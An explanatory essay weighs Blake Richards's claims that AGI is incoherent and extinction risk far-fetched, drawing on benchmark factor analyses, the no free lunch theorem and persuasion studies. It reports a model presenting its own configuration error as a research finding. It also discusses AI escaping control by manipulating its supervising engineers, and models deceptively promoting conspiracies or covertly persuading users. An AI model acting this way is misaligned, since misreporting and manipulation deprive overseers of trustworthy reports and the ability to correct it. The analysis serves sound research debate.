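# Blake Richards's argument against general intelligence and AGI, and his dispute with AI extinction risk

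## What Richards means by intelligence, and why he says it has no single measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people do. Some researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Some of them consider superintelligence an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher in Montreal, argues that intelligence comes in many task-specific forms, so AGI is not a coherent concept. He also thinks extinction by a rogue AI is too far-fetched to be a global priority.

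Richards works on how brains and artificial neural networks learn. He earned a first degree in cognitive science and AI at Toronto and then, in 2010, a doctorate in neuroscience at Oxford. He is now an associate professor at McGill University and a core faculty member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Google Research's staff profile, *Blake Richards*, describes the McGill post as part-time and lists him as a research scientist on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. In September 2026 Schmidt Sciences named him one of eight winners of its Polymaths Award, which will provide up to $2.5 million over five years for his plan to build AI models of individual minds. The project has something in common with his views on intelligence. As Giuliana Grabina reports in *Blake Richards wins Schmidt Sciences Polymaths Award* (2026), he would like to stop asking whether a person has depression and instead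 ask where that person lies in a vast space of possible minds.

Richards has set out his view of AGI and its dangers in three main places. The first is a 2022 conversation with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast The Inside View. The second is "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk", a 2023 article in the magazine Noema that he wrote with three co-authors. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, founded the Google team where Richards now works, according to MIT's Poggio Lab. The third is an interview with Jon Krohn of 7 November 2023, the Super Data Science Podcast's *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)*, which contains his fullest definition of intelligence and is his latest known statement on AGI. A programme from UQAM, a Montreal university, lists a talk by him in June 2024 on the Turing test in the age of large language models, and his recent papers cover other subjects,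 such as the energy use of brains and machines. His known statements on AGI therefore date from the time of the 2022 and 2023 models, and he may have changed his views since.

### Intelligence as adherence to a norm

Richards defines intelligence relative to a norm, a standard for what is desired and what is not. He told Krohn that "intelligence is the ability to adhere to the norm". A different norm gives a different kind of intelligence, and nothing in the definition favours one norm over another. Evolution has given people norms of survival and reproduction, which lead to more specific ones such as staying safe, finding food and raising a family. Other norms are social, and by these an intelligent person can do what a colleague or employer asks.

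In machine learning, an engineer trains a neural network using a loss function, a formula that calculates how wrong the network's output is, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce that number. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Richards described loss functions, and the reward functions that some systems learn to maximise, as the way engineers quantify the norms they want a system to follow. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule, measure how well the system follows those norms. His example is image recognition. People can tell a dog from a car, the percentage of pictures a program labels correctly is a fair measure of whether it can too, and he is content to call a rising score an increase in that kind of intelligence.

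The definition is broad enough to count a thermostat as intelligent, by the norm of keeping a room at 20 degrees. Richards comes close to accepting this, since he says that arguably all of computer science is about getting computers to do useful things according to some norm. He reserves "artificial intelligence" for systems that can meet the sorts of norms that people can meet, including planning the steps towards a goal and doing what others in an organisation ask.

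A chess engine, an image classifier and a good colleague can each be judged by three norms. The scores here, out of 100, are invented.

| | Winning at chess | Labelling photographs | Doing what a team asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Good colleague | 30 | 98 | 90 |

The colleague beats the classifier on all three norms, so any sensible measure will rank the colleague higher. But sensible measures can disagree about the colleague and the chess engine. If $s_i$ is the score on norm $i$, the overall score is $G = \sum_i w_i s_i$, and somebody has to pick the weights $w_i$. Equal weights give the colleague 73 and the engine 33. With 80% of the weight on chess and 10% on each of the other two norms, the engine wins 80 to 43. Choosing the weights means deciding what matters, which amounts to adopting another norm.

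This is the most defensible reading of Richards's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity because there are many norms for it. He puts the point more strongly himself, telling Krohn that measuring AGI is "almost impossible". He does not think AGI exists as a unitary thing.

In the same answer, however, Richards conceded that if a system improves on more and more of a huge collection of metrics, it is reasonable to say that it is getting closer to something like AGI, or to call it "more generally intelligent". He would judge a person the same way, by whether they do well on the SATs (the American college entrance tests) and can also write an essay that the public likes. Later in the interview he said that generality, the ability to do many different tasks and meet many different norms, is what makes people intelligent. He also expected that with enough data and larger models, AI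 would become broadly good at most of the things people use to measure human intelligence. But he thought language models would need something like episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, to match people across as wide a range of tasks.

Someone who uses "AGI" in the ordinary sense may still disagree with Richards's claim that intelligence has no single measure. Researchers can test that claim.

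### Whether scores on different tests rise together

The existence of many norms does not rule out a common factor. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g*, underlies people's performance on different mental tests, because those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real ability or a statistical summary, but the correlations exist. If AI models show the same pattern, one number could capture most of the information in a long list of benchmark scores, and Richards's conclusion would not follow from his premise.

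Language models do show it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations for all 15 pairs among six well-known benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. The paper then applies principal component analysis to the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most, and that sum accounts for 90% of the variation. If $p$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the sum's share of the variation is $(1 + (p-1)r)/p$. Five unrelated benchmarks would therefore give 20%, and reaching 90% requires correlations of nearly 0.9.

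Nineteen models is a small sample, but larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac found an "Artificial General Ability" factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

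The variation in scores that the general factor leaves unexplained has some structure. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor, but two of its tests, a broad academic exam and a set of mathematics word problems, correlated more closely than the factor could explain, apparently because both contain mathematics. A test of common sense and a test of factual accuracy were negatively correlated once the factor was accounted for. The same paper cites a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one programming benchmark and one hard knowledge benchmark barely correlate (0.04), though some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

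This evidence counts against Richards's flat denial, but less than the percentages suggest. A factor describes how members of a population differ from one another, and here the population is language models. Newer models tend to be larger and to have had more and better training data, which helps on nearly every test, so their scores would rise together even if the underlying skills were quite separate. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. The result also depends on which tests are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its own 75% partly to a flaw in current benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing.

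A factor found among language models also may not hold for anything else. These samples include no chess engines, for example. If people are added, no single ranking of people and models fits the results on every test. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

### One index and two models

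The research group Epoch AI nevertheless publishes a single measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Its main purpose is to let people compare models released years apart, when the older tests have become too easy to separate the newer models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. In that theory, each test-taker has an ability $C$, each question has a difficulty $D$, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version that chance is $1/(1+e^{-(C-D)})$, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. Because some models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can place all the benchmarks, and then all the models, on one scale.

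The line is an assumption of the method, which gives each model a single ability however uneven the model's performance is. The existence of the index is therefore no evidence against Richards. But a single number would predict individual scores badly if benchmarks had little in common, so the index's usefulness is some evidence against him.

It predicts less well near the top of the scale. Even a factor that explains 90% of the variation leaves a typical benchmark with an unexplained spread of about a third of its standard deviation ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$). That spread is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but large enough to change the order of two strong ones. Epoch's own breakdown includes an example. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's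 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

Epoch has also tested models on its staff's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades each task against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They did better at well-defined jobs like coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

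A later round covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors of those two. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. The test used one organisation's work, graded by that organisation's taste, so the result is not a general verdict on the models, but it does show that a model can lead on the general scale and still fail at a particular job. In November 2026 the consultancy SemiAnalysis published its own comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, in which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and they criticise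 rival benchmarks for choosing fields by share of the economy. They were openly choosing weights, as in the chess example, and a list of software tasks alone probably would not have put Astra first. Richards is right on this point, since which model counts as the most capable depends on what one wants done.

But AGI in the ordinary sense does not need a single measure. An AI can do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people do if it reaches human level on each of a long list of norms. In the invented table, a system that scored at least 30, 98 and 90 would match the colleague however the scores were weighted. People can argue about what belongs on the list, but Richards already gives a rough one when he describes artificial intelligence as the ability to meet the norms that people can meet. Epoch's test of its own work has the same form, with a separate rubric and pass mark for each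 task. Hong and colleagues removed one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. They did not need to settle how intelligent Fable is overall to do so.

The lack of a single measure is therefore a poor reason to call AGI incoherent. To rule AGI out, Richards needs the further premise that no one system could pass everything on such a list. He supports this premise with the no free lunch theorem, the result that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible task. He also questions how far training on one task improves performance on another.

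## Whether one system can be good at everything we want

Richards argued on The Inside View in 2022 that no system can be good at every possible task. He called this mathematically proven because it follows from the no free lunch theorem. He also claimed that no single system will do everything people want from AI, such as protein folding, managing traffic, manufacturing new materials and having a conversation about your grandmother's latest visit. He said he had no proof of this second claim, only an intuition that he suspected Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared.

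He still accepted that AI systems could be very powerful. He said that humans show human-level generality is possible, and he did not rule out an AI somewhat more general than a person. But he expected separate systems for scientific discovery, controlling robots and conversation.

The claim about all possible tasks is true but hardly matters for AGI. The claim about everything people want would matter much more if true, but it needs other evidence because the theorem does not support it.

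### The theorem, with four inputs

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms by their errors on inputs outside their training data. He showed that for any two algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on the same number of possible problems, so all algorithms have the same average error if every possible problem counts equally. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result in 1997 for search algorithms, which look for the best solution to a problem, such as the shortest route through a set of cities.

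A small case shows why. Suppose there are four inputs, each correctly labeled either A or B, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible worlds. A learner sees the first three labels and has to guess the fourth. If it sees AAA, two worlds are still possible, AAAA and AAAB, and either guess is right in only one of them. This is true for each of the eight combinations of labels the learner might see, so every learner, however clever, is right in exactly 8 of the 16 worlds.

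Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the ways to label all the inputs that fit what a learner has seen. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ labels already seen, there are $k^{n-m}$. For any unseen input, each possible label appears in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them. If they are all equally likely, the chance of guessing that input's label correctly is therefore $1/k$, whatever the learner has seen.

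All of this assumes the 16 worlds are equally likely. Suppose instead that the world is fairly regular, so that AAAA and BBBB together have half the probability and the other 14 worlds share the rest equally. Three simple learners then do as follows.

| Guess for the fourth label | All worlds equally likely | Regular worlds more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever label was more common in the first three | 50% | 71% |
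| Whichever label was less common | 50% | 29% |
| Always A | 50% | 50% |

The first learner is right in AAAA and BBBB, which each have a probability of 1/4, and in six of the other worlds, which each have a probability of 1/28, so it is right 71% of the time. The same strategy makes it always wrong in AAAB and BBBA, but those two worlds are rare.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that nobody has justified the equal weighting. It amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since after a million As in a row the next label would still be a coin toss. They prefer a weaker result that needs no weighting. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem that another algorithm does well on. This is enough for Richards's claim about all possible tasks.

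Wolpert does not read the theorem as a description of the real world either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he denies that the theorems recommend weighting all problems equally, and explains that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. But he warns that unequal weights do not by themselves favour anyone's preferred algorithm. In the four-input case, putting the extra weight on AAAB and BBBA instead would make the second learner win.

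### Why a generalist need not be mediocre

Richards added on the podcast that a true jack of all trades would be "just mediocre at everything". The remark draws on a textbook graph of performance across all possible problems. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, the area under the curve is the same for a general-purpose classifier as for a specialised one, so a generalist can apparently handle a wider range of problems only by giving up peak performance.

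But nearly all of the problems on that graph are noise. A learner can do well on every problem that people care about and offset this with terrible results on problems that nobody will ever have. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Among all strings of $n$ bits, the fraction with a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string is at most $2^{1-k}$. For $k = 21$, that limit is about one in a million. Real data sets are highly compressible, so they make up a tiny fraction of the data sets that the theorem averages over.

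Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether very different tasks share enough structure for one kind of learner. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into images, and trained computer vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. In another experiment, language models gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even when the models had random settings and no training. These experiments show that a learner with a general bias toward simple patterns can be useful well outside the field it was designed for, though they don't show that a vision network is the best tool for predicting delays.

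Philosophers have long asked whether anything justifies that preference. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with arithmetic on a clock of 19 numbers. Suppose an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits the same data and turns 0 into 9. Experience with other functions does not settle the matter, because learning from that experience is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring short programs, where "short" depends on the information the learner already has. In Wolpert's view, such proposals simply assume a particular weighting of the possible worlds.

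This dispute does not help Richards, because specialised systems also depend on the world being regular. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is useful only if new proteins fold by the same rules as known ones. If the theorem were a good reason to expect general-purpose AI to fail, it would be an equally good reason to expect AlphaFold to fail.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the theorem that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a range of tasks. That seems right, but AGI in the ordinary sense already specifies a range, the intellectual tasks that people do. That range has vague boundaries, but it is very different from the set of all possible tasks. Richards acknowledged the difference on the podcast when he said that the full set includes "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs AI to do.

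### What the Gato results showed

Richards supported his claim about everything people want with evidence on transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. He said that language models transfer impressively to other language tasks, but that nobody had convincingly shown they transfer to whatever task one wants. He cited DeepMind's 2022 paper on Gato, a single neural network that could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. By his account, Gato's results still showed better transfer from training within one domain than from training across all tasks.

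He probably meant a comparison on four tasks that DeepMind had kept out of the training data. The researchers trained one version of Gato on all the other data, a second only on data from the same domain as the new task, and a third only on text and images, with no data from games or robots. A fourth version had no earlier training. They then trained all four on a limited number of examples of each new task.

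Data from the same domain was more useful than unrelated text and images. But a commenter on the interview pointed out that the version trained on everything, including the same-domain data, almost always did better than the version trained on the same domain alone. An exception was an Atari boxing game, where no earlier training seemed to help. Richards would be right if the amount of training were fixed, because a thousand relevant examples are more useful than a thousand irrelevant ones. This evidence suggests that a developer who can use both kinds of data has little reason to leave either out, but it comes from only four tasks and a model that is small by today's standards.

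DeepMind's later work on robot arms supports the same conclusion. In *RoboCat* (2023), a model trained on a limited set of tasks did worse on those tasks than a model trained on them and many more. The first model could still learn a new task from 100 to 500 demonstrations, including one on a robot with twice as many moving joints as any it had trained on. But all these tasks involved robots handling objects, so the results show transfer between related tasks, which Richards had already accepted. They provide little evidence of transfer between unrelated tasks, such as reading novels and managing traffic.

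### "General" and "universal"

Critics of Richards mostly accept the theorem but deny that AGI has to be good at everything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 reply to the interview that "general" has two senses. It means "without exceptions" in "a general proof" but something looser in "Boston generally has nice weather", and Byrnes uses the looser sense for the G in AGI.

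Byrnes also thought that Richards's list sounded impossible because Richards was picturing the wrong kind of system, a single trained network that directly outputs protein shapes, traffic signals and sympathetic remarks about grandmothers. A competent person who needs to know a protein's shape downloads AlphaFold rather than working it out in their head. If AlphaFold did not exist, they might read the literature and try to build it. An AI as general as a person could do the same. Byrnes imagines giving the young John von Neumann, an exceptionally versatile mathematician, a computing cluster, the relevant literature and 30 years to build a protein-folding system. He might well succeed, and with other equipment and another 30 years, he might build a good traffic system.

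Byrnes argues that working out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, takes much the same skill in every field, even in fields as different as protein folding and traffic control. This premise matters most, and the von Neumann example makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. In practice, teams of specialists build such systems, but people specialise partly because nobody lives long enough to learn everything. An AI could run many copies of itself, and a larger model could learn two trades where a smaller one had room for only one.

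Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction in December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough moves in memory. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it is learning. But he argued that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

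The Turing machine argument is weaker than Hassabis's distinction. A laptop with unlimited time and memory could find the answer to almost anything by trying every program, but nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason. People are impressive because they learn so much with limited time and memory. Hassabis's reply about chess is better. Humans may play chess badly, but they invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun and Hassabis agree that people can do a wide range of things but not everything. They disagree about whether to call that "general", and the answer doesn't affect what AI a company could build.

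### The case for specialists

LeCun and three co-authors have since developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), the strongest recent case for Richards's conclusion. They argue that a system with limited resources will do better on a task if it concentrates on it. Training on several tasks can worsen performance when the tasks require conflicting changes to the network's settings, a problem researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold succeeded because its designers chose the data, the architecture and the measure of success for a single problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI could match specialist systems at both folding proteins and folding laundry.

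They are probably right about systems with equal resources, but part of their argument proves less than they need. They reason that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But people want AI to do many tasks, not infinitely many, and the same training can improve performance on several tasks that share structure. Specialists in different subjects also have to learn many of the same things; for example, a medical model and a legal model both need to understand English.

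AGI also only has to match people, who are poor at folding proteins, so it does not have to beat every specialist system. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a single system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. Many large language models already do something like this, with parts of the network that switch on only for certain inputs. This is evidence for specialisation, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, but the user still gets one system.

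Their alternative to AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by how fast a system learns new tasks. By their definition, such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. This is a higher standard than AGI in the ordinary sense, which only has to match people, so someone worried about AGI would have no reason to feel safer if LeCun built this instead.

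*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) offers more concrete evidence for specialised models. It reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and protein structures, and finds that language models have not generally replaced specialised ones. In one study, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. In another, describing the same network of connections in different words changed a language model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A single author selected and reviewed the papers, and much of the work predates the latest models. Still, the review is good evidence that turning every problem into text has drawbacks. Rezaee also reports that language models often work best when they direct specialised tools, as in Byrnes's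 example.

### General-purpose models in 2026

On the Super Data Science Podcast in November 2023, Richards predicted AI with broad competence. This is consistent with his 2022 view, which allowed for a "remarkably wide range" of abilities, but it leaves fewer tasks that would need specialist systems.

In October 2023 Noema published "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Richards's co-author on the magazine's essay about extinction, and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. Richards has said that AGI does not exist, but much of this disagreement is about how good a system has to be, and at how many things, before it counts as general. One can accept both that the models of 2023 were useful on a very wide range of tasks and that no single quantity measures their intelligence.

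Protein work is a good test because it was on Richards's list and is the standard example of a job for specialized systems. OpenAI once built such a system too. Its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model trained on protein data enriched with information about evolution. By mid-2026 a general-purpose model could do some of this work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at carrying out protein-design procedures and at reproducing published AI tools for biology. Reproducing a published tool is easier than inventing AlphaFold, but it is a fair part of what Byrnes described four years earlier.

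SecureBio's findings weaken Richards's claim that no single system can be good at everything people want, but they don't refute it. They cover only one field, and the claim could still hold for traffic or new materials. Richards also expected one kind of system for robots and another for conversation, but Gato was already a partial exception, since it could both chat and control a robot arm. How much the protein work weakens his claim also depends on whether a model that uses specialised tools is still one system.

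In the 2022 interview, Richards said that human society contains artists and scientists, and becomes good at all their tasks by calling on different people for different ones. He said AI could work the same way, but wondered to what extent one would call the result AGI. Byrnes replied that he absolutely would, and that AGI should be able to find, build and call on other systems as needed.

A reasonable test of whether a set of specialised models amounts to general intelligence is who coordinates them. If a scientist has to choose the protein model, run it and decide what its output means, the scientist is still supplying the general intelligence. If the AI does these things, the number of networks involved makes no difference to the person who asked for a protein. Richards may well be right that the best protein model and the best traffic model will always be different programs, but an AI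 that could choose between them, and build a third when neither would do, would still be general in the sense that most people care about.

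## Whether specialised intelligence rules out runaway self-improvement

Many arguments for AI risk involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. If each generation arrives faster than the last, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to respond. Many writers call this the singularity. On The Inside View in 2022, Richards argued that the singularity is unlikely because intelligence is task-specific. An AI that is good at writing AI code might not be good at anything else. If it writes a successor that codes even better, the successor will only be better at coding, so there is no "runaway train" of improvement across all abilities.

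He added that a dangerous AI would have to know how to get around people's control, which would involve manipulating them. He did not think a system that was really good at programming would be particularly good at that. He offered the argument as an intuition, and conceded that a coding AI might produce other AIs that are good at other things and that people might keep getting better at building AI with AI's help.

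### What a coding specialist could build

The first premise turned out to be false, although the best programming AI could have been as narrow as a chess engine. The leading coding models are general-purpose language models. The models that Epoch AI tested on coding, for example, also designed graphics and planned research projects, though they are better at some of these tasks than others.

Even if an AI could do nothing but write AI code, Richards's conclusion would not follow, because a program can have abilities that its author lacks. Chess engines, for example, beat the people who write them. An AI that plays chess badly could write a chess engine, a protein model and a traffic controller, and replace all three with better versions whenever its programming improved. Richards accepts that a coding AI might build such things, but his argument considers only the series of coding AIs that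 each build the next. Someone worried about the system as a whole would also count the other programs those AIs build.

Some abilities would be harder to add than others. A chess program can learn by playing against itself and counting its wins. A protein model eventually needs laboratory results, and a program that talks sensitively about your grandmother needs someone to judge which replies are sensitive. In Richards's terms, someone has to supply the norm, which skill at coding does not provide. His view therefore supports the weaker conclusion that improvement would spread quickly to tasks whose results are easy to check reliably, and more slowly to the rest.

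### Feedback without general intelligence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this argument in a reply to the interview. He accepted that making an AI better at coding need not make it better at anything else, but he denied that this rules out a singularity. In the feedback loop he described, more ideas lead to more output, which leads to more "people", who produce more ideas. Here the extra people are copies of the AI. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a discovery that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, even if none of them is smarter than before.

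Whether this process runs away depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose the first doubling of the AI workforce takes a year, and each later doubling needs $k$ times as much research as the one before. Because the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes $k/2$ times as long as the last. If $k = 1.6$, the second doubling takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64, and any number of doublings fits within $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ years. If $k = 2.5$, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last and growth slows. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the AI can do anything besides research.

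It does leave out other limits. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and more copies of an AI do not create more chips. Shah points out in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* that measuring an AI's capabilities usually helps researchers work on them, but if an AI already does well at most tasks that take a week, the obvious test of setting it difficult tasks becomes slow. Limits like these are better reasons to doubt runaway self-improvement than the claim that intelligence is task-specific.

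Shah also argued in the original exchange that the case for AI risk depends mainly on whether AI systems become significantly more capable than humanity, rather than on self-improvement. Ordinary research by people could also produce such systems, only later. If so, Richards's argument could at most show that people will have more time to prepare.

### How much AI research AI can do

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found signs that coding assistants were slowing down experienced programmers, although the programmers believed they were working faster. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the study was part of the reason he moved his median date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2029. The study tested tools that are now well out of date, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

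Epoch's tests on its own staff's work are more recent, and since Epoch studies AI, they also test AI research. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65%, well short of full automation, and open-ended work held them back. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at reproducing AI tools for biology, which is close to Richards's own example of a coding AI that makes AIs for other purposes. Neither result shows how much AI speeds up development of the next model, which is what the feedback argument most depends on.

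Forecasters can only guess whether and when AI will automate AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026) that AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031, and that the resulting feedback could then fit four or five years of progress into one. He thinks AI research is especially easy to automate because its results are easy to verify. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, instead counts AI research among "fuzzy" tasks, where success is hard to measure and progress on checkable tasks may not carry over.

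Each is right about part of the work. A researcher can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but may need a year to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Epoch's results show a similar split. If people still have to do the fuzzy part, it limits the overall speed. Suppose that part takes 20% of the time. Even if AI reduced the other 80% to nothing, research would go only five times as fast. That would not be a runaway, but it would be about as much acceleration as Greenblatt expects from full automation.

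### Programming and manipulation

There is much more direct evidence on whether a system that is good at programming can also influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

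| Human persuaders | Shift by humans | Extra shift by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not close the gap. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years raised them by 6.6%.

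The persuaders were general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which also write code. The researchers gave them instructions on how to persuade but did not train specialised persuaders. The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Even that tie is a problem for Richards's claim, because a system that also writes code argued as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

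Other research supports this result. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models, which are popular with programmers, were the most persuasive.

But Richards was talking about manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process through deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to manipulation in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans talk to a model, which had permission to lie, about a conspiracy theory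 they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who talked to a model promoting the theory reported more trust in AI than those who talked to one debunking it. Corrections later reversed the effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. That refusal is a safeguard, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do.

Covert influence in everyday use looks much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard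 deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot was presumably also built on a general-purpose model, since it had to handle ordinary conversations for eight weeks.

Effects also fade, and people outside experiments can ignore a chatbot. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first three experiments, mostly about ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms whose text-message chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of targeted voters.

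These results give good reason to doubt that AI can easily change a whole country's politics. They are less reassuring about AI that escapes human control, because it might need to convince only a few people, such as the engineers who supervise it. Those engineers read its reports as part of their job, so they may be more like the attentive participants in the experiments than like voters ignoring a text message. No experiment here tests that case, but the evidence undermines Richards's reason for expecting AI to be good at programming without also being good at manipulation.

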